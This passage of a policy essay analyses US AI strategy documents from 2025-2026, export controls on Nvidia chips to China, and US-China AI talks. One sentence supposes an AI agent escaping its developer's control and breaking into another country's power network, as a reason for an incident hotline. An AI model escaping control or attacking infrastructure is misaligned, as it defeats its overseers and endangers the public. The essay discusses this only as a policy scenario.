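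Market share is a more practical definition of winning than dominance because an official can look it up. It also makes allies and customers part of success, which a contest between laboratories does not. But Helberg named no percentage and did not say whether to count chips sold, models downloaded, revenue or users. The choice matters because a free open-weight model can have a very large share of use and almost none of revenue.

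He acknowledged that his fronts can conflict. A country that exports a technology loses some of its qualitative edge, he said, because more people then have it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose buyers outside the United States and China need 1,000 units of compute a year, and a tenth of what American companies sell them ends up serving a rival through smuggling or remote rental.

| | Strict controls | Loose controls |
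|---|---|---|
| American sales | 600 | 900 |
| Rival's sales | 400 | 100 |
| American market share | 60% | 90% |
| American compute that reaches the rival | 60 | 90 |

Loose controls are clearly better for market share. Whether they are better for the size of the lead depends on facts that aren't in the table. Under loose controls, the rival gains 30 units of American compute but loses 300 units of sales, which leaves it less money to improve its own chips. However, if its factories are already running at full capacity, it can keep the 300 unsold units for its own laboratories, so its compute rises by 330 units in the same year that America wins the market.

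Helberg answered that better safeguards could reduce the leakage. That would help with the 90 units in the bottom row but would not affect the chips the rival keeps at home.

Competition for market share also has no natural end. A share of 90% this year can be 60% in five years, and Helberg himself gave an example when he said that BYD and other Chinese carmakers were crushing Volkswagen and its European peers. AI customers may be less likely to switch than car buyers, because they build software around the system they use. If so, a government could reasonably decide at some point that the American stack was secure enough as the default and turn to other things. No official has proposed such a point. When Helberg's interviewer asked what success for Pax Silica would look like in six months or a year, he talked about logistics and industrial capacity but did not describe a result.

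### A to-do list or a roadmap?

It may be unfair to expect the Plan to describe an end-state. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that it sets out policy goals "for near-term execution by the Federal government", and that its objective is to recommend things "this Administration can deliver". Most of the text does this, with recommendations ranging from faster permits for data centres to apprenticeships for electricians. The recommendations usually name the department in charge but don't set a deadline.

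Executive Order 14179 supports this defence. In it, Trump set an open-ended aim in January and asked his staff only for a plan to achieve it. They could hardly have replaced that aim with a finite one in July. On this view, the gap is in the order's single sentence of policy, not in the Plan.

But two lines after "near-term execution", the same three men called the Plan "our roadmap to victory", which implies a destination. They also compared the task to the space race, promised a renaissance and called for an enduring alliance, all of which go beyond a list of tasks for one administration. Two months later, Kratsios (2025) enlarged the claim in *AI’ve Got a Plan*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, calling the Plan "a giant leap" that furthered the first steps Trump had taken towards American AI dominance in 2018.

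The Plan sets out a long-term sequence of steps for electricity but not for relations with other countries. The electricity chapter begins with stabilising today's grid, moves on to getting more out of existing power lines, and ends with new sources such as advanced geothermal energy and nuclear fusion. It calls this sequence a strategic blueprint for the twenty-first century. The third pillar, which covers relations with other countries, starts with exports and controls but does not describe what the United States would do once its allies had bought the technology and its adversaries had gone without it.

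## What do the military documents of 2026 say an advantage is for?

The AI Action Plan dealt with medicines, power stations and trade as well as defence. Two documents from 2026 deal only with the armed forces and intelligence agencies: the Pentagon AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out in January, and NSPM-11, which Trump signed in June. Hegseth wrote mostly about moving faster. Trump promised a "decisive" and "enduring" advantage, but did not say what outcome it would decide.

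### A race "for the foreseeable future"

Hegseth's strategy is a six-page memo to senior officials and commanders, dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). (The Pentagon has used that name alongside its statutory one since September 2025.) The memo opens with Trump's sentence from Executive Order 14179 about sustaining dominance to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and security. Hegseth then gives the armed forces a narrower purpose, to become "more lethal and efficient" by building on their existing lead in using AI.

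A military advantage could serve to deter a war or to win one. The memo mentions deterrence once, in describing Project Grant, one of seven "pace-setting projects" that Hegseth wanted the rest of the department to follow. The project would turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Presumably commanders would vary the pressure on an opponent and study its reactions, instead of stationing forces and guessing whether they had any effect. That could help officials judge how much deterrence is enough, but any further detail is in internal papers or the memo's classified annex. The memo is about as brief on victory. Hegseth refers to "war-winning efforts" and to updating software faster than the enemy can adapt, but he doesn't describe a war, an opponent or an outcome.

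He has much more to say about speed. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", and he set targets to match:

- Vendors must be able to deliver their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release.
- Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- The AI office ranks projects by speed and impact and reports on them every month.
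- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.

The military has a sound reason to want speed. Suppose an opponent needs eight weeks to counter each new drone tactic. If the Pentagon can field the next tactic in six weeks, its forces always have one that works. If it takes ten, they spend two weeks of every ten without one. The 30-day target also addresses the fear in 2024 that slow adoption would waste American laboratories' lead. But the benefit in this example comes from being faster than the opponent, and Hegseth's targets measure only the American side, so officials could meet all of them without knowing whether they were ahead.

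Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Governments often accept more risk in wartime and can return to normal rules when the war ends. The race Hegseth described has no stated finish, so the memo does not tell officials when to become more cautious again.

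*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he announced a new command to bring the military's drone programmes together. His lesson from Ukraine was that an army needs a system built to adapt, rather than any one type of drone. In the same speech he called for "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come". The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which generally means forcing an opponent to spend more on stopping an attack than the attack costs to launch. An analyst could measure that for each battle, but the results would not show when the larger competition was over.

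### What NSPM-11 promises

Section 1 of the White House memorandum lists three things AI can do for national security: protect American forces, enable precise operations that harm fewer civilians, and help the United States keep "technical overmatch" against adversaries and strategic competitors. Overmatch is military superiority large enough that an opponent cannot expect to fight on equal terms, and it is the only one of the three benefits that requires a rival to be behind.

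The section ends with a promise to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The memorandum's public text names no adversary and gives no test for whether an advantage is decisive. It defines eleven terms, but not "overmatch", "advantage" or "adversary".

Trump's policy for achieving the advantage has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies are to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Under "adaptation", they are to adjust commercial or open-source models to their needs, and build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. "Assurance" covers testing and requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Accountability" prohibits using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

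All four pillars concern how American agencies buy and run AI. Section 4(a) orders officials to close the "capability gap" between the models available to the American public and those available to the agencies. Trump expected quick access to models to ensure overmatch, which is plausible only if American models are already better than a rival's or American forces use them better.

Supporters described the purpose in similar terms. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the memorandum as a way to modernise defence and intelligence institutions. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* presented it as an attempt to speed up innovation and secure a technological advantage.

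### Control over American suppliers

In his assessment with Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the purpose of NSPM-11 is instead to manage dependence. The government is a large customer for a technology that it did not design and cannot replicate, so it uses contracts, partnerships and penalties to gain some control over the companies that make it.

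A dispute earlier in the year gave officials a reason to want that control. The Pentagon wanted to use the AI company Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, which barred the model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

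NSPM-11 turned the government's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, which are the only arrangements in the public text with a time limit.

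The rule has an obvious military justification, since a commander cannot rely on a system that its maker might switch off during a battle. But it can also work against the aim of overmatch, because if an excluded company has the best model, American forces will have to use a worse one. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The Pentagon had some protection against this loss because it had announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks.

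### What Trump dropped and kept from NSM-25

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum says NSM-25 was rescinded because it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces too dependent on single vendors. Neither reason clearly refers to NSM-25's objective on international governance, but that objective disappeared too.

| NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|
| Lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No objective for the AI industry as a whole; agencies get its best models quickly and help willing companies protect them |
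| Use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards | The subject of all four pillars, with commanders and agency heads accountable |
| Build a stable and responsible framework for international AI governance | No equivalent |
| Success depends on American preeminence and on leadership in setting norms | No definition of success, but a promise of "decisive and enduring" advantage |
| Strategy on international norms, with guidance on engaging competitors | Strategy for sharing intelligence findings with allies |
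| No rule against suppliers disabling systems | No company or adversary may be able to disable a system that American forces depend on |

Horowitz sees more continuity than change in policy for the national security agencies themselves, and the comparison largely supports him. Both presidents wanted faster procurement, more computing facilities, more technical staff and better protection for American models. Trump added a concern about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise finds that Trump kept human accountability and language on civil liberties, but dropped several layers of review before agencies could use a system.

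What the United States wanted from other countries changed much more. Section 4(e) contains the only remaining diplomatic task. It tells the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI technology, uses, governance and policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department is to develop a strategy for working with allies against those threats and sharing the findings with them where appropriate. Biden had sought to build international governance, but this section lists foreign governance as a possible threat. The wording is broad enough to cover an ally's regulations if they put American companies at a disadvantage. The section sets no deadline and does not mention talks with a competitor.

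Trump also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance", which appears to cover the framework published alongside it. That framework listed prohibited uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for high-impact ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 gives agencies little idea of how to protect rights. Trump wanted the memorandum to equip the people who safeguard "the American way of life", and if agencies gain an advantage by weakening civil liberties, they damage part of what they are supposed to defend. However, EPIC was writing four days after the signing, and Trump had ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, which could supply some of the missing detail.

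### The overdue rules on autonomous weapons

Trump set deadlines for eleven tasks, with four due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and seven within 120 days, by 3 October. The public cannot easily check all of them, because one is a classified annex and others concern internal procedures.

The best-known task is an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current public version dates from January 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out.

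The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December, three months after it was due. It has kept to a faster timetable for the command that would use many of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operations by 1 October.

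A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if a rapid update to the directive sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, whose job in 2022 included updating the directive, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliable weapons (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

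Congress may settle part of this itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make human judgement and the existing review process legal requirements. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would restore a safeguard similar to one in Biden's framework. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Like the directive, the bill concerns how American forces may fight, so a country could follow its rules even if the competition never ended.

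### Is overmatch an answer in itself?

It may be a mistake to expect a military document to describe an end-state, because deterrence has to work for as long as somebody might attack. On this view, overmatch is a complete answer to what an advantage is for. The United States wants to be so strong that nobody will fight it, and rivals can do as they like short of war.

NSPM-11 never mentions deterrence, and Hegseth's memo mentions it only in the line about Project Grant. Deterrence is still a reasonable purpose for armed forces, and the Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy discusses deterring China, so it is fair to assume that officials had it in mind.

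Even so, an aim with no end date can still have a size. Suppose a rival values a successful attack at 100 and would lose 100 if the attack failed. If *p* is its chance of success, attacking makes sense only when

100 × *p* > 100 × (1 − *p*),

so when *p* is above 50%. An American advantage that cuts the chance from 60% to 30% deters the attack. Cutting it further to 5% deters the same attack again, at extra cost. A planner might still want a margin for error, because a rival that overestimates its chances twofold would take 30% for 60% and attack. The required advantage also grows with the prize. If success were worth 400 to the rival, it would attack at anything above 20%.

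Strong overmatch could therefore be justified where a rival badly wants something. But officials can't work out how much is enough unless they know which attack they want to prevent and what the rival would gain from it, and neither document gives that information.

Deterrence also fits AI less well than it fits nuclear weapons. Drexel notes in *Promethean Rivalry* that nuclear weapons are largely confined to deterrence, while AI improves everything from logistics to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon plans to use AI every day, whether or not there is a war to deter, whereas a nuclear arsenal can succeed without ever being fired.

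It is also unclear what a "decisive" advantage would decide. The word could mean that the advantage is large enough to settle any war that broke out. This meaning fits a memorandum about equipping the armed forces, and it is compatible with "enduring", since the United States could keep such an advantage for decades without a war. It would give a rough measure of success, but it would not describe relations with rivals in peacetime. "Decisive" could instead mean that the competition is over because no rival can catch up. The United States would then have to choose what to do with its position, and NSPM-11 says nothing about that choice.

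The first meaning is more likely, but a rival may not want to rely on it for its security. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will respond with preventive sabotage. Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that recommended a two-generation lead in chips. If they are right, an attempt to gain a decisive advantage could provoke an attack that a more limited advantage would have deterred. In 2022 Biden's officials wrote that the United States and China could coexist peacefully. NSPM-11 gives no such assurance to any adversary.

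## What future has American policy offered China?

In NSPM-11, Trump promised a decisive advantage over every adversary but did not say how those adversaries would live with it. His administration had come closer to an answer the previous winter, in two broader strategies that discuss China directly but AI only briefly. Trump has also met President Xi Jinping four times since October 2025 and has agreed to sell China some AI chips that earlier controls had blocked.

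### "A decent peace"

The Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) opens by saying that American strategies since the Cold War have been "laundry lists of wishes or desired end states" that never clearly defined what the country wanted. It says Americans need to know "what, exactly, it is we are trying to do and ...".

Trump's officials wanted a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship" with China. Trade would be balanced and focus on non-sensitive goods, while American strength deterred a war. They hoped this would help the American economy grow from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s. Unlike Reagan's officials, who had sought political change inside the Soviet Union, they said they did not want to impose democracy on countries with other traditions.

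The strategy also says that the purpose of staying ahead economically and technologically is to prevent a major war, and that this is the best way to do so over the long term. It lists deterring a conflict over Taiwan as a specific aim, "ideally by preserving military overmatch". Unlike the public text of NSPM-11, the strategy gives planners a specific attack to prevent, so they can at least estimate how much strength is enough.

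Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, dated 23 January 2026. The strategy says the goal is to stop China or anyone else from dominating the United States and its allies. The goal is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them". To do this, American forces would build a "denial defense" along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, so that any attack there would fail. The result would be a "decent peace" on terms that favour Americans "but that China can also accept and live under".

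American policy has offered China a future in which the Communist Party would stay in power, China could prosper, and the two countries would trade and keep their armed forces in regular contact. In return, China would have to respect American and allied interests. None of the AI documents comes as close to describing an end-state for China. Hegseth's department promised peace if potential opponents keep their demands "reasonable and cabined", but it did not say how it would judge what is reasonable.

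The tone also differed notably from how past administrations discussed China, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026). The 2022 strategy made competition with China its theme, whereas Hegseth's never calls China a competitor.

### Can a decent peace include dominance?

The White House strategy rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States. Four months earlier, the AI Action Plan had opened with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". These positions are less contradictory than they seem, because a country can lead in a technology without ruling others. If preeminence deters war, as the officials argued, a lead in AI could also help keep the peace they wanted.

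It is unclear how large a lead that peace requires. Once a denial defence can reliably defeat an invasion, further superiority adds little. Such a defence could succeed even if Chinese laboratories had models as good as the American ones, provided that American and allied forces could still stop the landing. An unchallenged position in AI requires a larger lead, because a strong Chinese model challenges it even if China threatens nobody. Chinese officials may also find it hard to believe that Washington does not want to strangle their country while its export controls limit the chips that Chinese hospitals can buy.

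Hegseth set out both aims in the same month but did not reconcile them. Two weeks before the defence strategy, he signed the AI memo that predicted a race "for the foreseeable future". The strategy mentions AI once, as one of the technologies that would help American factories make more weapons.

Brookings' *How China reads the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy* reports that Chinese analysts widely treat the White House strategy as a transitional document, shaped by domestic politics and limited resources, rather than a settled American consensus. Chinese readers therefore have reason to be cautious about the offer, since a temporary assurance is of little use to a government deciding whether to spend ten years building its own chip industry.

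### What the two governments agreed before 2026

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should talk about AI, and the officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the meeting the first official bilateral dialogue on AI, with modest results. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites it as a reason to send delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts.

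The first concrete result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. One obstacle was that bilateral talks on AI and nuclear security would expose a difference between China and Russia.

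Three weeks earlier, Biden had imposed a similar rule on American agencies in the framework published with NSM-25. Xi had now endorsed one of the norms that Biden wanted other countries to adopt. But the statement did not provide for inspections, and probably neither leader gave up much by agreeing to it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It shows that the two governments can agree on AI when the agreement doesn't change their relative positions.

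Trump's first meeting with Xi after returning to office, in South Korea in October 2025, was mainly about trade. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. The United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

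Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. Beijing had imposed controls on them in response to American technology controls. The deal showed that Washington was willing to bargain over at least some of its export restrictions. That makes the restrictions easier to end, but officials usually justify them by the danger China poses, and Washington can lift a restriction in exchange for minerals whether or not that danger has lessened.

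### From "strategic stability" to "minimum guardrails"

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had also agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aim as keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Rivals can easily share this aim because it would make both safer without causing either to fall behind.

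"Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear strategy that usually means a condition in which neither side could gain by striking first. During the Cold War, it rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. A decisive advantage for one side would undermine this stability, yet Trump promised such an advantage in NSPM-11 less than three weeks after the Beijing visit. The leaders may have meant only that they wanted calmer relations, but if they meant the term in its technical sense, the commitment to strategic stability conflicts with the promise in NSPM-11.

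They repeated the phrase at their next summit, in Washington in late September, and this time the two governments announced specific steps on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main passage of the American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

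The Chinese State Council's version, which the International Business Times quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical. The main difference is that the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", a name Trump prefers, while Beijing kept "AI". CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole.

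An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped a company's control and broke into a power network in the other country, officials there would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack. A direct line would let them ask, and a prompt and credible answer might stop them from retaliating. Such a channel makes a rivalry safer but does not bring it closer to an end. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, and the Cold War continued for more than 25 years.

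Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September, just after the summit, Trump told reporters he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published on 2 October, reports that he again turned down such calls. He also announced a voluntary accord that the leaders of six large American technology companies had signed to address concerns about AI.

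Trump may have used "integrate" to mean sharing technology, which he could refuse while still talking with China about accidents. But his reason applies to cooperation more broadly. Biden had treated an American lead as a position from which to shape common rules, whereas Trump treated it as a reason not to open up at all. If the United States also intends to lead permanently, that reason would hold unless China caught up, and Washington would then have less to offer in a negotiation.

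It is less clear what the leaders agreed at their most recent summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they decided to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Other accounts stress their disagreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports that Trump opposed global rules.

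These accounts can all be right, since two governments can accept a few guardrails between themselves and still disagree about worldwide regulation. But "minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a list of forbidden uses to a limit on training, so the phrase alone commits neither country to much. The dialogue and the incident channel from September, which both governments announced in writing, are firmer commitments.

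Outside experts disagree about what such talks should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, instead urges the two governments to discuss how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

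The talks would probably be easier to sustain if they excluded export controls. But that would also rule out the most obvious exchange, in which the United States loosens its controls in return for limits on Chinese AI that it can verify. Officials would discuss the dangers of the AI race but not the export controls the United States is using to try to win it.

### The H20 and the H200

While the diplomats talked, the Trump administration changed its mind several times about which chips China could buy, mainly Nvidia's H20 and H200. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a processing score of about 2,400, well under the American threshold of 4,800. The H200 has the same score as the H100, about 15,800, but more memory.

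In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia warned of losses of up to $5.5 billion. In July the company said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators had meanwhile summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which the company denied existed, and they discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

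Trump made a larger concession on 8 December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25%. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Days earlier, the White House had released a security strategy recommending that trade with China focus on non-sensitive goods, whereas the government controlled exports of the H200 because the chip was sensitive.

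Under terms it set in January 2026, the Commerce Department would consider applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold, and had memory bandwidth below a set limit. A US laboratory had to test the chips first, and sellers had to show that exports would not leave American customers short. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. The government collected its 25% as a tariff when the chips arrived from factories in Taiwan for testing, which avoided the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

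Permission to sell attracted few buyers at first. According to Fudan University, Trump said as he left Beijing on 15 May 2026 that China had not approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to", and that "they want to develop their own". The day before, US trade representative Jamieson Greer had said that chip controls were not a major topic at the summit.

In November 2026 American policy moved back towards denying China advanced chips. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access, issued on the day of the Shenzhen summit, made it harder for Chinese companies to rent such chips in other countries' data centres. Renting had been one way to use the chips that Trump still refused to sell them.

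### Would a dependent China be further behind?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, but would sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, added that a ban on sales would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, and that Huawei could use the income to improve its chips and compete elsewhere.

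Under this theory, sales prolong the lead because Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, which makes switching later expensive, and Chinese chipmakers lose customers they need to improve. The sales also give American companies money for research. The approach resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, because the fourth-best American chip gets better every time a new best one appears. Commerce did not adopt a sliding scale, since its January limit was a fixed number that officials would have to raise.

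Critics answered that the sales would shorten the lead. In a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and other former officials and specialists called the H20 decision a strategic misstep. They argued that the H20 was better than its processing score suggested, because its fast memory suited it to running trained models. More compute of any kind would also let Chinese laboratories run more experiments and serve more customers.

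An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose Chinese factories make 100 units of compute in the first year, and American companies could sell China another 60 units every year. Chinese output grows by 50% a year without American sales. With those sales, it grows by 30% if the competition hurts Chinese chipmakers, and still by 50% if it does not. The table shows the compute China adds each year.

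| Year | No American sales | Sales that slow Chinese chipmakers | Sales that do not slow them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 150 | 190 | 210 |
| 3 | 225 | 229 | 285 |
| 4 | 338 | 280 | 398 |
| 5 | 506 | 346 | 566 |

If sales slow the Chinese industry, China adds more compute than it would without them for three years, and less from the fourth. Chips last for several years, so the running total matters more than any single year, and with these numbers the total stays higher until the fifth year. Lutnick's theory therefore requires waiting several years for a benefit, and it works badly for anyone who expects the most important advances in AI within the next two or three years.

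If sales do not slow the Chinese industry, China is ahead in every year and the critics are right. This could easily happen. Chinese factories may be unable to meet demand, partly because of American controls on chipmaking equipment, and would then sell everything they make whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Or the Chinese government may protect its chipmakers by ordering companies to buy from them.

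Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 and H200 suggests that it was protecting Chinese chipmakers, and Trump himself said in May 2026 that China was holding back because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fewer sales also mean less compute for China, which limits the harm the critics feared. But Beijing's reluctance is poor evidence that a policy meant to make China dependent on American chips would work.

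Washington had also weakened its own offer. China's dependence on American chips gives the United States influence only if it might cut off the supply, but that risk gives Chinese companies good reason to look for other suppliers. By stopping H20 chip sales in April 2025 and then promising in July to resume them, American officials showed those companies how quickly the supply could disappear.

### Beijing's reply

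China has officially responded to the American goal by saying that no country should dominate AI and that all countries should govern it together. On 26 July 2025, three days after the AI Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang spoke at a conference in Shanghai where the Chinese government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The governance plan calls for international cooperation on safety and technical standards, a central role for the United Nations, and help for developing countries.

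Xi promoted the proposed organisation at a summit of Pacific countries that autumn. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged Trump directly to support safeguards at the White House in September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs. Chinese officials had made similar appeals for some time. MIRI, a research institute in California that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In one from 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations called for regulation to stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse".

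Beijing had several motives for this position. A country that is behind loses little by proposing rules that would restrain the leader. China's offer of help to developing countries also competes with the American export programme for the same customers. China also aims to lead, and a 2017 government plan set the goal of making it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These motives do not make the safety concerns false, but they give Washington reason to ask what China would give up.

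China has not publicly answered that question. A commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing finds contradictions on both sides. Washington wants to discuss shared risks but treats Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing has called for substantive technical talks without setting a clear agenda or specific objectives. The commentary argues that, as a result, many of the proposed topics have come from the United States.

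The Trump administration has rejected China's approach to AI governance. The AI Action Plan recommends ways to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

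### Three futures and a missing settlement

American policy has pointed China towards three futures that partly conflict: exclusion, dependence and managed rivalry. The 2022 chip controls and the alliance built on American technology point to exclusion. The White House strategy goes furthest in this direction, stating that all countries should face a choice between an American-led world and a "parallel one" influenced by distant powers. The chip sales point to dependence, which requires Chinese companies to keep using American technology. A government can combine exclusion and dependence by selling older chips and withholding newer ones, as Trump tried to do, but each step towards exclusion makes dependence less attractive to Chinese buyers.

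The defence strategy's "decent peace" and the summits' "strategic stability" describe a managed rivalry, in which both countries prosper and neither attacks. This is the most developed of the three futures, and the only one presented as something China could accept. It also allows for limited agreements, such as the statement on nuclear weapons and the incident channel. Neither strategy settles whether a managed rivalry would allow China to have AI as good as America's, and the same administration's AI documents strongly suggest that it would not.

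No American strategy document offers China a settlement in which it accepts limits on its AI that outsiders can verify and the United States removes its chip controls in return. None treats an equally capable China as a tolerable result, and none proposes developing AI jointly, which Trump has refused in person. The documents also set no conditions for moving from one future to another, such as conduct that would turn China from an excluded country into a customer.

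American policy leaves Chinese planners to prepare for several possibilities at once. If they expect exclusion, they need their own chips. If they expect to depend on American chips, they need an alternative in case the supply stops. The limited agreements reached so far do not guarantee them any chips. Building a domestic industry is therefore prudent for Beijing in almost every future that American policy has suggested, including dependence, which American officials hoped would discourage it.

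## Do the documents plan for AI powerful enough to make a lead decisive?

In each future that American policy has suggested to China, the competition is long, and a country that falls behind has years to respond. That would no longer hold if AI systems took over most of the work of designing better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then grow very quickly, perhaps until no rival could close it, and the American government would have to decide at short notice what to do with the lead.

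### How months could turn into years

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States is six months ahead of its rival when American AI becomes able to do most AI research. American research then runs at ten times its ordinary speed, and the rival's research speeds up by the same amount six months later. Both countries stop advancing after the equivalent of 100 months of ordinary research because of some limit, such as a shortage of electricity or new ideas. The table measures progress in months of ordinary research, counting from the level at which AI can do most AI research.

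| Months since American AI took over | American progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
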